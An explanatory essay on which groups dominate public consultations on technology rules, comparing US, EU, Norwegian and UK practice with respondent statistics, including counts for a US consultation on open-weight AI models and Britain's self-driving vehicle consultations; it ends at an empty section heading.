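# Who Dominates Public Consultations on Emerging Technology Rules

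## What does it mean for a group to dominate a public consultation?

A public consultation is a published invitation by a public body for written views on a planned rule or policy, and anyone may respond. Consultations matter more when the subject is a new technology, because officials have little experience with it and the people who understand the product best often work for the firms that make it. Political scientists who study the responses often worry that businesses submit too many of them and so shape the rules. Fraussen, Albareda and Braun (2020), in *Conceptualizing consultation approaches*, call the dominance of business interests a recurring concern and cite studies at national, European and international level.

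"Dominance" is an imprecise word, though, because a campaign can send an agency a great many comments and change nothing, while a trade association can get the clause it wanted with a single letter. How much each achieves depends partly on what officials must do with the responses, and those requirements differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

### How a consultation runs

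Public consultations follow much the same steps everywhere. A public body publishes a paper with its proposal or questions, and people and organisations, known as respondents, submit answers before a deadline. Officials read the answers, usually publish some account of them, and then decide. Sometimes the body first issues a call for evidence, a more open request for information made before a detailed proposal exists.

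In the United States, the main consultation procedure is notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (National Archives text), an agency must publish notice of its proposed rule, citing its legal authority and giving either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. It must then let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. After considering them, it must issue the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The comments go into a docket, the public file of the proceeding.

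Comment periods on US federal rules generally last 30 to 60 days and can reach 180 days or more for complicated rules (Office of the Federal Register, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, 2013). The agency must base its decision on the whole record, including comments, scientific data and expert opinion, rather than on the number of comments for and against. In the published rule, it must respond to the major criticisms and explain why it did not choose other options. If the comments persuade it to make major changes, it may publish a supplemental proposal, but it can adopt minor changes without one. An objector who thinks the agency ignored a serious point can challenge the rule in court.

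An agency can skip notice for interpretative rules and general statements of policy, or when it finds good cause to think consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Act's duties apply only to rules, so when an agency requests comment to write a report, as US officials have done on AI, the Act does not require it to respond to the comments.

The European Commission works at an earlier stage of lawmaking. In principle it alone may propose EU legislation, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then amend its proposals. The Commission's *Stakeholder consultation* (2023), a chapter of its staff handbook, allowed twelve weeks for a public consultation. Staff who wanted separate feedback on the call for evidence could publish it first, normally for four weeks, and launch the consultation afterwards. The Commission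 loosened these rules in April 2026. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it undertook to try to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire, with targeted consultations of chosen groups alongside. Where several consultations cover the same initiative, it may cut the twelve weeks by up to six. People can comment again once a formal proposal exists. For example, the Commission took feedback for eight weeks after it adopted a draft law on energy and tyre labels in June 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *Public invited to weigh in on EU energy and tyre labelling overhaul* (2026).

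The EU treaties require the Commission to consult broadly, and its own "Better Regulation" rules set out the details. Those rules give staff eight weeks to publish a factual summary of a public consultation. An opinion article on Euronews (2026) argued that respondents should also get a breakdown of the most common arguments, with clear replies from the Commission. In its April paper, the Commission conceded that stakeholders had complained of insufficient feedback. It promised to notify respondents automatically when a summary appears, which is less than the replies the article called for.

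The Commission put forward proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy without full impact assessments or public consultations, arguing that they were urgent. The European Ombudsman's decision on the Commission's compliance with its "Better Regulation" rules (2026) records a finding that the procedural shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. The Commission has since listed what may count as urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". It says it will in principle still hold a call for evidence in urgent cases. The civil society organisations that had complained found the criteria too vague to restrain the Commission.

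The Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018* guide consultations by British government departments. They have no legal force, although a particular statute may impose a duty to consult. Departments should consult while a policy is still at a formative stage and should not ask about matters on which they already hold a final view. A consultation should last for a "proportionate" time, with no fixed length. Departments should take the responses into account and, within twelve weeks, publish how many they received and how these informed the policy, or give a reason for the delay. When a member of parliament asked how the Cabinet Office monitored compliance, it replied that the principles are high-level guidance and that departments are legally responsible for their own consultations, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions.

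An American agency that makes a rule must answer its critics, a British department should, and the Commission has a firm deadline only for a summary. In all three systems, officials and outsiders also communicate outside the written responses. US agencies talk informally with interested organisations before proposing anything, and the Commission runs expert groups and workshops by invitation. Because a study of online consultations alone would miss organisations that took part in other ways, Fraussen and colleagues traced 2,617 organisations through several channels across 41 EU laws.

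### Numbers, material and outcomes

Respondents fall into several groups. Business covers firms and their trade associations. Professional bodies represent practitioners, such as lawyers or engineers, rather than the makers of a product. Advocacy groups are non-profit organisations that campaign for a cause or for affected people, on issues such as privacy, road safety and disabled people's rights. Academics, research institutes, public authorities and private individuals also respond. Published tallies do not always separate these groups. For example, the Commission's tally for the call for evidence behind its April paper has no row for professional bodies, so an engineers' society has to go under another label.

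The simplest way for one of these groups to dominate a consultation is to send the most responses. Fraussen and colleagues measure this dominance in numbers. They exclude private citizens and anonymous replies because they are asking whether consultation corrects or reinforces a bias towards business among organised interests.

A group can also dominate by supplying most of the material, including the pages, test data, legal argument and cited research, even if it sends few responses. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this danger information capture, which means gaining control over a regulatory decision through the volume and complexity of the information supplied. To look for it directly, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources that commenters cited in 40 US dockets on AI and compared those cited by business, universities,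 civil society groups, government bodies and individuals. Supplying most of the material should matter most where officials are not allowed to decide by the number of responses. In a US rulemaking, a mass comment campaign, in which one group organises many identical or nearly identical submissions, adds about one argument to the record however many people sign, while a single comment with new and persuasive data can oblige the agency to rethink.

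A group can also dominate the outcome by getting the rule it wanted. Researchers usually measure this by preference attainment, which is how much of what a group asked for appears in the final rule. A trade association that got four of its five demands does well on this measure, but it may have had no influence if the agency meant to grant those four from the start. Preference attainment counts agreement and luck as well as influence, and separating them is the hard part of any study of lobbying success.

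Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than dominance, because it means that a regulator acts in the interest of those it regulates instead of the public. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Firms sometimes ask for rules that serve everyone, such as a common technical standard. Proving capture requires showing that the public got something worse than it otherwise would have.

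Groups can also gain an advantage well before anyone drafts a rule, through framing, which means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it becomes the basis for judging the rule. Suppose a ministry is considering limits on who may download powerful AI models. People worried about misuse have to argue for an exception if officials treat this as a question of innovation, while developers have to if officials treat it as a question of safety. The same comments would carry different weight depending on the framing.

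### Twelve per cent or forty-six

Dominance in numbers is harder to measure than it looks because the result can depend heavily on the denominator. For example, in February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, requested comment on open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, for a report to the White House. The request was open for five weeks and contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) sorted the 326 submissions by how the respondents described themselves.

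| Respondent | Submissions | Share of all 326 | Share of the 85 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% | – |
| Firms | 30 | 9% | 35% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% | 11% |
| Research bodies | 25 | 8% | 29% |
| Non-profits | 17 | 5% | 20% |
| Others | 4 | 1% | 5% |
| *Business (firms and trade associations)* | *39* | *12%* | *46%* |

Business sent 39 submissions, which is 12% of the total but 46% of those not sent by individuals. One could truthfully report either that private citizens far outnumbered industry or that business was the largest organised bloc. Non-profits sent 17 submissions.

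The choice matters even more when comparing consultations. The European Commission's call for evidence on better regulation drew 288 submissions, including 100 from business associations and 22 from companies. Business therefore made up 42% of the total, compared with 12% in the American consultation. Most of that gap comes from how many individuals wrote in, and very little from how business behaved. Only 31 of the 288 submissions came from citizens. Without them, business has 122 of 257 submissions, or 47%, almost exactly the American figure with individuals excluded. The match is partly luck, because the two consultations covered different subjects and sorted their respondents into somewhat different categories.

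Researchers also exclude some comments from their totals. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and ended with 2,664. They removed 10,452 short submissions, four-fifths of them from individuals, and dropped mass campaigns. That is sensible in a study of cited evidence, since short opinions rarely cite any. But a business share calculated from the remaining comments would be a share of long, documented comments, not of everyone who wrote.

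Submissions also differ in how many parties they represent. A trade association may submit on behalf of hundreds of member companies, while a firm submits only for itself. Associations outnumbered companies 100 to 22 in the Commission's consultation, while firms outnumbered associations 30 to 9 in the American one. The "individual" label can also hide a commenter's interests. Of the 241 individuals who wrote about open-weight models, 81 gave no name, though some of those mentioned a job, such as artist or systems engineer. A systems engineer may well work for a company with a stake in the outcome.

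A large business share also does not imply a common position. Companies that release their models' weights and companies that sell access to closed models want different things from a rule on open weights, so the 39 business submissions may not represent a single bloc.

### What share would be fair?

Even if everyone agreed on the denominator, calling 46% too much would require some idea of the right figure. Participation bias is a gap between the mix of respondents and a stated baseline, such as the people or organisations that the rule affects, but the definition leaves the choice of baseline to whoever alleges bias. The law is little help. The American statute refers to "interested persons" and the European Ombudsman, summarising the EU treaties, to "parties concerned", while the British principles mention the full range of people, business and voluntary bodies affected. These phrases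 describe whom officials should hear without implying a proportion.

Aaronson and Moreno measure participation against the whole population, and fault the United States, Australia and Colombia for hearing from less than one per cent of it. That bar is very high. The American request drew roughly one submission for every million inhabitants, so even a hundred times the response would have fallen short. Population is also a poor guide to what individual commenters represent, because they choose themselves. The anonymous commenters on open-weight models leaned strongly towards open systems, but it would be rash to assume that the American public does too.

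There is no census of affected organisations, which might otherwise be a better baseline. If nine in ten of them are companies, a business share of 46% under-represents companies. People who complain of business dominance usually have a different standard in mind, something like an equal hearing for each side of the argument, however many organisations support it. That standard is defensible, but it rests on a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from counting submissions.

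Businesses could reasonably be expected to respond more than other groups, because they bear the cost of complying, can be ruined by a badly drafted rule, and know the technology. A US agency that proposes a significant rule has to estimate its costs and benefits and consider alternatives, and for a new product, the companies that make it hold most of the cost data. Fraussen and colleagues report the common argument that officials mainly need technical information and that business groups are better equipped to provide it because they have their own data, expert members, and lawyers who can turn a demand into a workable clause. On this view, a consultation with mostly business responses has reached the people who have useful information.

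The opposing argument concerns the people who don't respond. A safety rule might cost ten firms £10 million each and save twenty million people £5 each, so that the total cost and the total saving are both £100 million. Each firm will pay a lawyer to write a response, but hardly anyone will give up an evening for £5. The economist Mancur Olson made this reasoning famous in the 1960s, and Fraussen and colleagues rely on it when they note that business interests face fewer problems of collective action. The public's silence shows that each person has little at stake, but it isn't evidence that their combined stake is small. They may also know things that the firms do not, such as how a product fails for blind pedestrians or people with unusual names.

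A defender of the American model can reply that officials weigh arguments rather than count votes, so one good comment on behalf of the twenty million would be enough. I think this is half right, in that 39 submissions should not beat 17 just because there are more of them.

A good argument that nobody submits never enters the record, and officials have no duty to answer it. The number of comments therefore matters mainly because more comments make it more likely that someone will raise a given fact or objection, and less as a count of votes. People without an organisation are unlikely to have theirs raised.

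As a modest remedy, the British principles advise departments to consider approaching groups that may not respond to traditional methods, such as older, younger or disabled people, and note that charities may need more time to respond than businesses. A department that follows this advice can change who responds without having to decide what the right mix of respondents would be.

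## Who usually answers when regulators ask for views?

Political scientists have counted the share of responses that come from business in thousands of consultations, most of them in Europe. Nobody can say what that share ought to be, so they compare one kind of consultation with another. Business responds to almost all consultations, and the number of other groups that respond depends largely on which public body is asking and what it is asking about.

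### The EU's specialised agencies

The European Union has agencies that advise on its laws and fill in their details, in fields such as banking, medicines and food safety. Political scientists identified as many participants as they could in 358 consultations that ten of these agencies held in 2013 and 2014. They looked up each participant, usually on its own website, and recorded whom it represented. They also separated the businesses that an agency regulates from other businesses. In a chemicals agency consultation, for example, a paint manufacturer counts as regulated but a car maker does not.

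The agencies received 6,442 responses, about 18 per consultation. The regulated industry sent 58% of them and other businesses another 14%. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and trade unions together sent 5%.

| Field | Regulated business | Other business | NGOs and unions | Professional and research bodies | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 86% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
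| Energy | 86% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 3% |
| Medicines | 54% | 7% | 3% | 24% | 13% |
| Chemicals | 33% | 46% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Food safety | 29% | 12% | 11% | 24% | 24% |
| *All ten agencies* | *58%* | *14%* | *5%* | *11%* | *12%* |

The differences between fields probably depend largely on who holds the information. A regulator that wants to know the risks on a bank's books has to ask the bank, whereas a consumer organisation or a university laboratory can test food for itself. Chemicals look unusual because so many industries buy them, from electronics to car manufacturing. Buyers and makers may want different rules, so a high share of business responses can hide disagreement among businesses. In finance and energy, though, researchers have found that other industries mostly side with the regulated one.

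NGOs and unions consistently turn out in low numbers. They were absent from 70% of the consultations, while the regulated industry was absent from only 7%. Agencies could do little to change this by drafting their papers differently. The predicted share of NGOs and unions was 7% when the announcement was in plain language and 2% when it was highly technical. Asking specific questions instead of inviting general comments made no measurable difference. Timing helped somewhat, with a predicted share of 9% when an agency sought advice on future policy and 3% when it was deciding how to apply a law already passed. NGOs and unions had a higher share, 12% of seats, on the agencies' permanent advisory committees, whose members are fixed in advance.

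### The Commission's open consultations

The European Commission consults at an earlier stage, and the results there are more encouraging. *Countering Bias?* (Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger, 2019) studied 368 major Commission initiatives from 2011 to 2016. It used each initiative's impact assessment, which has to describe whom officials consulted and how, to record which types of participant took part through which channel. Nearly three-quarters of the initiatives had an open online consultation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one member of each group took part.

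| Group | Open online consultation | Stakeholder conference | Meeting with officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| Public authorities | 92% | 82% | 66% |
| NGOs | 66% | 51% | 34% |
| Individual citizens | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Trade unions | 20% | 16% | 14% |

Open online consultations reached the widest range of people, and Binderkrantz and colleagues conclude that the Commission may be able to offset business influence by choosing the right consultation format. The departments that ran the consultations also wrote the reports on them and had an interest in looking thorough, but Binderkrantz and colleagues thought the reports were fairly accurate because they gave exact dates, numbers and types of participants.

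This seems to clash with the evidence from the agencies, partly because the two studies measure different things. A consultation with ninety-nine companies and one NGO would count as reaching both groups in the Commission table, but as 99% business in the agency shares. Yet a gap remains when we compare only whether a group took part at all. At least one NGO or union took part in 30% of the agencies' consultations, while NGOs, even without counting unions, took part in 66% of the Commission's open ones. Business participation hardly differs, with the regulated industry appearing in 93% of the agency consultations and business of any kind in 90% of the Commission's.

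The Commission and the agencies also consulted on different things. The Commission writes impact assessments for initiatives likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, while the main choices are still open. The agencies mostly consulted on technical details that few people outside the industry had heard of. When researchers checked a sample of 20 agency topics for press and public interest, they found almost none.

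An open format does not lower the business share, however, because firms that officials would never have invited can also respond. Fraussen and colleagues compared EU laws for which the Commission used only invited formats, such as workshops and expert groups, with laws for which it also held an open consultation. Business made up 36% of participating organisations in the first group and 61% in the second. For a directive on selling insurance, business sent 77% of the responses to the open consultation, but made up 42% of the organisations at the workshop and 12% of those in the expert group.

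In the invited formats, most of the places that business did not take went to public authorities. Citizens' groups were scarce in both invited and open formats. Fraussen and colleagues counted professional associations as business, which raises the business totals a little, and left out private individuals, whom open consultations are best at attracting. Opening a consultation therefore brings in more kinds of respondent and, among organisations, a larger proportion of companies. Officials who want a balanced set of organisations have to invite them.

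### Brussels and the national capitals

Associations of companies made up about half of the EU sample in a study of 1,785 interest associations, a share similar to that in France and higher than in the Netherlands or the United Kingdom. Political scientists sampled associations active in the EU, those three countries and Germany, and classified them by their members. They were testing whether the business presence is due to Brussels itself, which people often blame because it is far from most voters and full of lobbyists.

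Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared groups in the same policy field, such as agricultural groups in Brussels with agricultural groups in Paris or London. Trade and market regulation, where the EU has exclusive powers, also attract business associations at the national level, so the EU hears from many companies largely because it regulates so much business activity. In 13 of the 91 policy fields they examined across the five systems, every association in the sample represented business, and in seven none did.

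Binderkrantz and colleagues cite a study by Anne Rasmussen and Brendan Carroll of 220 online consultations that the Commission ran between 2001 and 2010. Business was even more dominant in these consultations than among EU interest groups generally. Companies therefore organise more readily than other people do, and once organised they also answer more often.

### Individuals come in bursts

Individuals follow a different pattern, which is extreme in the American data. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of them, or 72%. About 25 million concerned a single 2017 proceeding on whether to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over others, and many of those came from mass comment campaigns. The National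 Institutes of Health received 18 comments in the whole period. Because the totals are so uneven, an average would not describe any actual consultation.

In the United States, it is hard to tell which comments come from individuals and which from organisations. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, gathered 786,197 comments sent to the Environmental Protection Agency from 2010 to 2022. The files available for download from the government's comment website leave out the name of the commenter's organisation, so Fan and Yao had to infer the type of commenter from the comment's title. One method attributed 29% of the comments to organisations, and a stricter one 14%. They also looked closely at 36 rulemakings and concluded that organisations and individuals tend to comment on different rules. If so, a figure such as 29% is an average across some rules that drew mostly companies and others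 that drew mostly residents.

Norway keeps much better records. In *Do government invitations to consultations shape stakeholder participation in public policymaking?*, Bunea and Nørbech (2026) used them to study 251,153 submissions to 4,062 government consultations held between 2009 and 2023. Individual citizens sent 42% of the submissions, but a fifth of those went to a single consultation, which attracted 21,557 citizens. No citizen responded to 67% of the consultations. The typical consultation received 24 responses, all from organisations.

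### Technical questions and public attention

How technical a subject is and how much public attention it gets partly explain when other groups respond. In *Explaining Participation Bias in the European Commission's Online Consultations*, Røed and Hansen (2018) assume that a group stays out when the effort and expense of answering outweigh what it expects to gain. A complex subject adds to the expense, because a small charity may have to pay a consultant to understand the questions. If the subject gets public attention, the charity has more to gain from answering, because it can show its supporters that it is campaigning on an issue they care about.

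Røed and Hansen examined more than 350 Commission consultations and found that public attention made participation more balanced only when the subject was less complex than average. On more complex subjects, participation stayed tilted towards groups such as business, even with public attention. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, they add that the Commission usually gives readers more guidance on the simpler subjects. Small groups therefore tend to get less help on complex subjects, where they need it most.

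Who officials hear from also depends on how broad the policy is. Binderkrantz and colleagues found that when the Commission regulated a particular business sector, officials had heard from business in 97% of cases and from NGOs in 61%. On general matters, such as the environment, consumer protection or policing, the figures were 76% and 74%. In Norway, consultations on environmental policy drew more responses than those on social policy, and those on economic policy drew fewer. Bunea and Nørbech attributed the environmental result to the subject's prominence in Norwegian politics.

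According to The Parliament Magazine's *Is the EU's consultation process broken?*, the European Commission's feedback website receives about 80 submissions per consultation. In 2020, NGOs built their own online platform for responding to a planned law on human rights and environmental abuses in company supply chains, and 120,000 citizens used it over four months. The subject was complex, but the campaigners had taken over the work of finding and understanding the consultation, which normally keeps citizens out.

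### Why groups answer, or stay away

Lack of experience is one of the less obvious barriers to responding. Of the 2,677 participants in the EU agencies' consultations, 65% took part only once, while 115 (4%) took part ten times or more. Regular participants already know the officials, the vocabulary and last year's paper, so each further response takes them less effort than it takes a newcomer, who has to learn all of this for one answer.

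What an organisation expects to gain helps explain why it may answer one consultation and ignore the next. A trade association whose members must comply with a rule has a reason to care about every clause, down to the reporting deadline. An environmental group cares whether the rule exists and how strict it is, and may reasonably stop taking part once that is settled. That would explain the fall in NGO and union participation that the EU agencies saw between early and late consultations. Norwegian organisations also responded less to secondary regulations than to bills that parliament would debate.

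Many groups don't know that a consultation is open. Norwegian ministries send invitations to organisations they think relevant, and Bunea and Nørbech estimate that raising the number of invitations from zero to 164 would double the expected responses, from 25 to 50. Citizens' responses rise too, although ministries invite only organisations and institutions. When the energy ministry consulted in 2022 on opening the seabed to mining, it invited 158 bodies, including the environmental charity WWF. WWF told its supporters, and many of the 980 individual responses were nearly identical. Ministries may send more invitations on matters that would have drawn many responses anyway, so some of the estimated effect is probably not due to the invitations. Invitations also have limits, because organisations that receive several requests at once run out of staff time, a problem known as consultation fatigue.

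Deadlines seem to matter less than campaigners tend to assume. In Norway, an extra month brought about nine more responses on average. In the EU agencies' consultations, the length of the period had no measurable effect on the mix of participants. A longer deadline helps a group that already plans to respond but lacks time, not one that has never heard of the consultation or can't follow it.

The evidence on questionnaires is mixed. Røed and Hansen suggest that explicit questions and more guidance would bring in a wider range of groups on complex subjects. In the agency data, however, set questions attracted much the same mix of groups as open requests for comment. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Commission CON-sultations* that the Commission's questions are often leading and leave little room for alternatives. Critics of a plan may therefore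 decide that answering would only lend it support.

People who take part in consultations tend to be more content with them. In 2012 and 2014 the Commission asked for views on its own consultation practice. Adriana Bunea analysed the answers and concluded that the Commission had created conditions for reducing bias, according to a summary by Binderkrantz and colleagues. But the answers came from groups that respond to Commission consultations, and groups that had given up on them were unlikely to be included.

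Language is a barrier to taking part in EU consultations, because the union has more than twenty official languages. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, recommended translating consultation documents into all of them for priority initiatives and those of broad public interest. It also recommended general questionnaires for the public and separate, specific questions for specialists, so that a citizen with a view on privacy would not have to answer questions about data formats. The auditors were satisfied overall with the consultations they sampled, but their main criticism was of the Commission's efforts to reach people.

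### What this predicts for new technologies

Rules for a new technology are often both technical and widely noticed. Evidence from the Commission suggests that public attention does little to balance participation in such cases, because the complexity keeps small organisations out. Public attention can still bring in individuals, who can say whether they fear or like a product without expert help. One would therefore expect many private citizens to respond, and business to be the largest group among the organisations. The responses to the American request for comment on open-weight AI models fit that pattern.

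The mix of respondents is also likely to narrow as a rule develops. A first paper asking whether and why to regulate will probably attract NGOs, academics and worried citizens. Later papers on test methods, reporting formats and exemptions will probably attract mainly the affected companies, although those details can determine how much protection the rule gives.

Two Norwegian consultations on internet rules show how much turnout can vary. When the culture ministry proposed blocking gambling websites without a Norwegian licence, it sent 388 invitations and heard from 53 organisations and 185 citizens. When another ministry consulted on implementing an EU directive on accessible websites and mobile apps, it sent 1,203 invitations and 47 organisations replied. Anyone who gambles online can see what a blocked site would mean, whereas the second consultation was about how to apply a directive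 the EU had already adopted.

The contrast between banking and food safety suggests that access to the product will matter too. If only the manufacturer can measure how a system performs, outsiders can contribute little beyond general concern, and manufacturers will submit most of the responses. More universities, consumer groups and rival firms should have something to contribute if they can test the system themselves. When many industries buy a technology, as they buy chemicals, its business customers will probably respond too, raising the business share of responses even when they disagree with the manufacturers.

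## Who answered the consultations on self-driving vehicles, and what changed?

Evidence from Brussels and Norway suggests that consultations on a new technology attract many private citizens while the questions are general, and mostly the affected companies once the questions become detailed. Britain is a good place to test this because public bodies there have consulted on self-driving vehicles repeatedly since 2018, on everything from first principles to the text of regulations. As predicted, fewer individuals responded as the questions became more technical, but large numbers responded again when the government asked about driverless taxis.

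The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to review the law on self-driving vehicles. Driving law assumes that a car has a human driver, whom the police can prosecute if the car runs a red light, so it leaves many situations uncovered when a car drives itself. The commissions published a consultation paper on safety approval and liability in 2018, another on passenger services without a driver in 2019, and a third in 2020 with 58 questions on the combined proposals. They made their recommendations in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and the Department for Transport has since been consulting on the rules that the Act left to ministers.

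### Who wrote in

The three consultation papers drew 178, 109 and 117 written responses. Responses to the first came to more than 2,600 pages, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019). The commissions also held more than 350 meetings with interested parties, according to *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles* by the IAAF, a British trade body for car-parts businesses.

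The table compares the first and third rounds with a call for evidence and a consultation that the Department for Transport ran in the summer of 2025. The call for evidence covered the safety principles that ministers will use when they approve vehicles, and the consultation covered permits for driverless taxis and buses. The third-round figures come from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2021). The department's counts, shown as shares of all responses, come from its *Automated vehicles* (2026) for the safety principles and its *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) for the permits. A dash means that officials had no such category.

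| Group | First paper, 2018–19 | Third paper, 2020–21 | Safety principles, 2025 | Passenger permits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 17% | 8% | 19% | 50% |
| Developers and manufacturers | 15% | 20% (with operators) | 9% | 5% |
| Transport operators | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| Trade bodies | – | – | 9% | – |
| Insurers | 7% | 8% | 11% | 5% |
| Lawyers | 15% | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| Research, consultancy and professional bodies | 18% | 10% | 13% | – |
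| Academics | 6% | 11% | 0% | – |
| Safety and road-user groups | 9% | 9% | 14% | – |
| Disability groups | 2% | 3% | 0% | – |
| Local government and highways | 5% | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| Emergency services | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Other public bodies | 4% | 7% | 3% | – |
| Other | – | – | 4% | 12% |
| *Total responses* | *178* | *117* | *80* | *169* |

In the first round, developers and manufacturers were one of the four largest categories of respondent, which were similar in size. Their share, with operators added, rose to 16% in the second round and 20% in the third, which the commissions put down to the technical nature of the third paper. But the number of industry responses fell slightly, from about 27 (15% of 178) in the first round to about 23 (20% of 117) in the third. The industry's share rose because responses from others fell faster. Individuals, for example, sent about 30 responses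 to the first paper, three to the second and nine to the third.

Half of the responses on passenger permits came from individuals, although the draft regulations were procedural, covering renewal windows and the suspension of permits. The consultation also asked about criminal record checks for staff, protection from assault and services for disabled passengers. People can answer those questions from their experience of taking taxis, including alone at night. Local authorities sent 25 responses because some services will need their consent, and the online form had extra questions for them. The automated-mobility sector sent nine.

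If individuals are excluded, as in the earlier comparison of American and European consultations, businesses made up about 27% of respondents in the first round, 30% in the third, 42% on the safety principles and 39% on permits. All four figures are below the 46% for the American request on open-weight AI models, but they depend heavily on how officials sorted the responses. The count leaves out commercial consultancies such as KPMG and Arcadis, and law firms such as Kennedys and DAC Beachcroft, which do much of their work for insurers. Manufacturers' associations had no category of their own until 2025. Some of the apparent growth in the business share may therefore come from changes in how officials labelled respondents.

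Some academics may have responded in 2025, although the third column shows that the department listed no response from academia. Respondents gave the department the names of twelve experts to consult, nearly all at universities. Two of the twelve, Jonathan Flower and Sally Kyd, had answered the commissions' papers in a personal capacity. If academics did the same in 2025, the department would presumably have counted them as individuals.

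The absence of disability groups is harder to explain. Respondents doubted whether vehicles would recognise wheelchairs, guide dogs and unusual ways of moving, and cited facial recognition systems that fail on non-white faces. But these concerns were mostly raised on disabled people's behalf, and one respondent told the department that disabled people needed to take part in designing the services from the start. The department has set up an accessibility advisory panel for the permit scheme.

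American agencies do not routinely produce tables like this one, because notice and comment does not require them to report how many comments came from carmakers and how many from cyclists. The federal dockets on automated vehicles and the comments on California's rules consist of individual submissions, so someone has to classify them to get a breakdown by group, as Fan and Yao did for environmental rules. The British shares are also a poor guide to the American ones, since a single mass comment campaign could swamp an American docket, which did not happen in any of these British consultations.

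### What the argument was about

The first paper asked mainly about safety approval and legal liability, but many respondents wanted to discuss other things. The Law Commissions noted that respondents often made their broadest points in opening remarks or in answer to the last, open question. Walking and cycling groups used that space to argue that vehicles should adapt to streets. Paths for All, a Scottish walking charity, thought that spending money on walking and cycling would almost certainly do more good than adapting streets for automated vehicles. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, feared that pedestrians would have new duties, such as wearing high-visibility clothing or carrying a phone that vehicles could detect. It also opposed any guard rails that would stop people crossing where they liked. Living Streets Hackney, a local pedestrian group, wanted to reduce and eventually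 end private car ownership.

The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the industry's trade association, asked the commissions to avoid rules specific to Britain and to align with those of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets international standards for vehicles. The commissions noted that manufacturers tended to want an international approach, while groups for vulnerable road users tended to want a national or local one. Manufacturers sell the same model in many countries, so a rule specific to Britain means extra engineering and paperwork for them. International standards, however, do little to address the bus lanes and crossings on the particular roads where cyclists meet these vehicles.

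Aviva, an insurer, agreed with the manufacturers about international technical standards, but insurers as a group cared most about data and liability. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident that an automated vehicle caused, and nobody has to prove fault first. To recover the money from the manufacturer, the insurer has to show what the vehicle was doing at the time, and the manufacturer holds the records. The first round persuaded the commissions that the law had to be clearer about what data to keep, who should keep it and for how long. In the overview of their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (January 2022), they recommended requiring the companies behind the vehicles to keep data and share it with insurers.

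Disabled people's organisations had two competing concerns. The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, which advises the government, hoped that fully automated vehicles would help people who cannot drive to get around, and did not want strict rules to block specialist adaptations by small firms. The National Federation of the Blind UK wanted assurance that a vehicle would detect a person with a white cane who could not see it.

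The commissions took up the concerns about streets in their second paper, which described a bad future in which empty vehicles circle city centres because driving costs less than parking. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a summary of the responses, shows which issues then went forward. A single national system for licensing operators had the support of 89% of those who answered the question, and 95% supported national safety standards for operators. Nobody opposed extending to operators the Equality Act duties that already apply to providers of land transport. The commissions kept these ideas in the project. They saw a strong case for road pricing, but thought it was a matter for the transport departments in London and Edinburgh. They also passed the responses about a cap on the total number of vehicles to the government.

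There were decent reasons for this, since road pricing affects every driver and many respondents disliked the idea of charging automated services differently from other traffic. But road-user groups had argued that the rules should also consider the number of vehicles and the space they take up, and the draft legislation dealt mostly with whether each vehicle is safe and who is responsible if it isn't. Local authorities had more influence. They asked for a say over services in their areas, and some permits require local consent.

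Respondents were most effective when they showed that a proposal would not work. The second paper had suggested making private owners of driverless vehicles responsible for insuring them, updating their software and removing them if they broke down, with a reserve power to make owners hire a licensed company. Many respondents doubted that private individuals could cope, and several suggested making a licensed operator responsible from the beginning. The commissions' final report recommended a licensed operator for every vehicle that drives itself with nobody in charge on board.

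The commissions also narrowed their definition of the "user-in-charge", the person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself. The third paper had allowed this person to be outside the vehicle but in direct sight of it. Respondents pointed out that no technology under development worked that way, and the final report dropped this option.

Respondents disagreed more about what a vehicle must do if it asks the user-in-charge to take over and gets no response. The commissions thought stopping in the lane could be enough, depending on how often it happened. A substantial minority wanted the vehicle at least to get out of the traffic first. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the full analysis of the third round, lists Cycling UK, the insurer AXA, Transport for London, several law firms and Mobileye, a developer of driving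 systems then owned by Intel, among these objectors. The commissions kept to their position, and their final report requires the vehicle to mitigate the risk "by at least coming to a stop". Counting businesses as one side would misrepresent this dispute, because Mobileye and AXA agreed with Cycling UK.

### How safe is safe enough?

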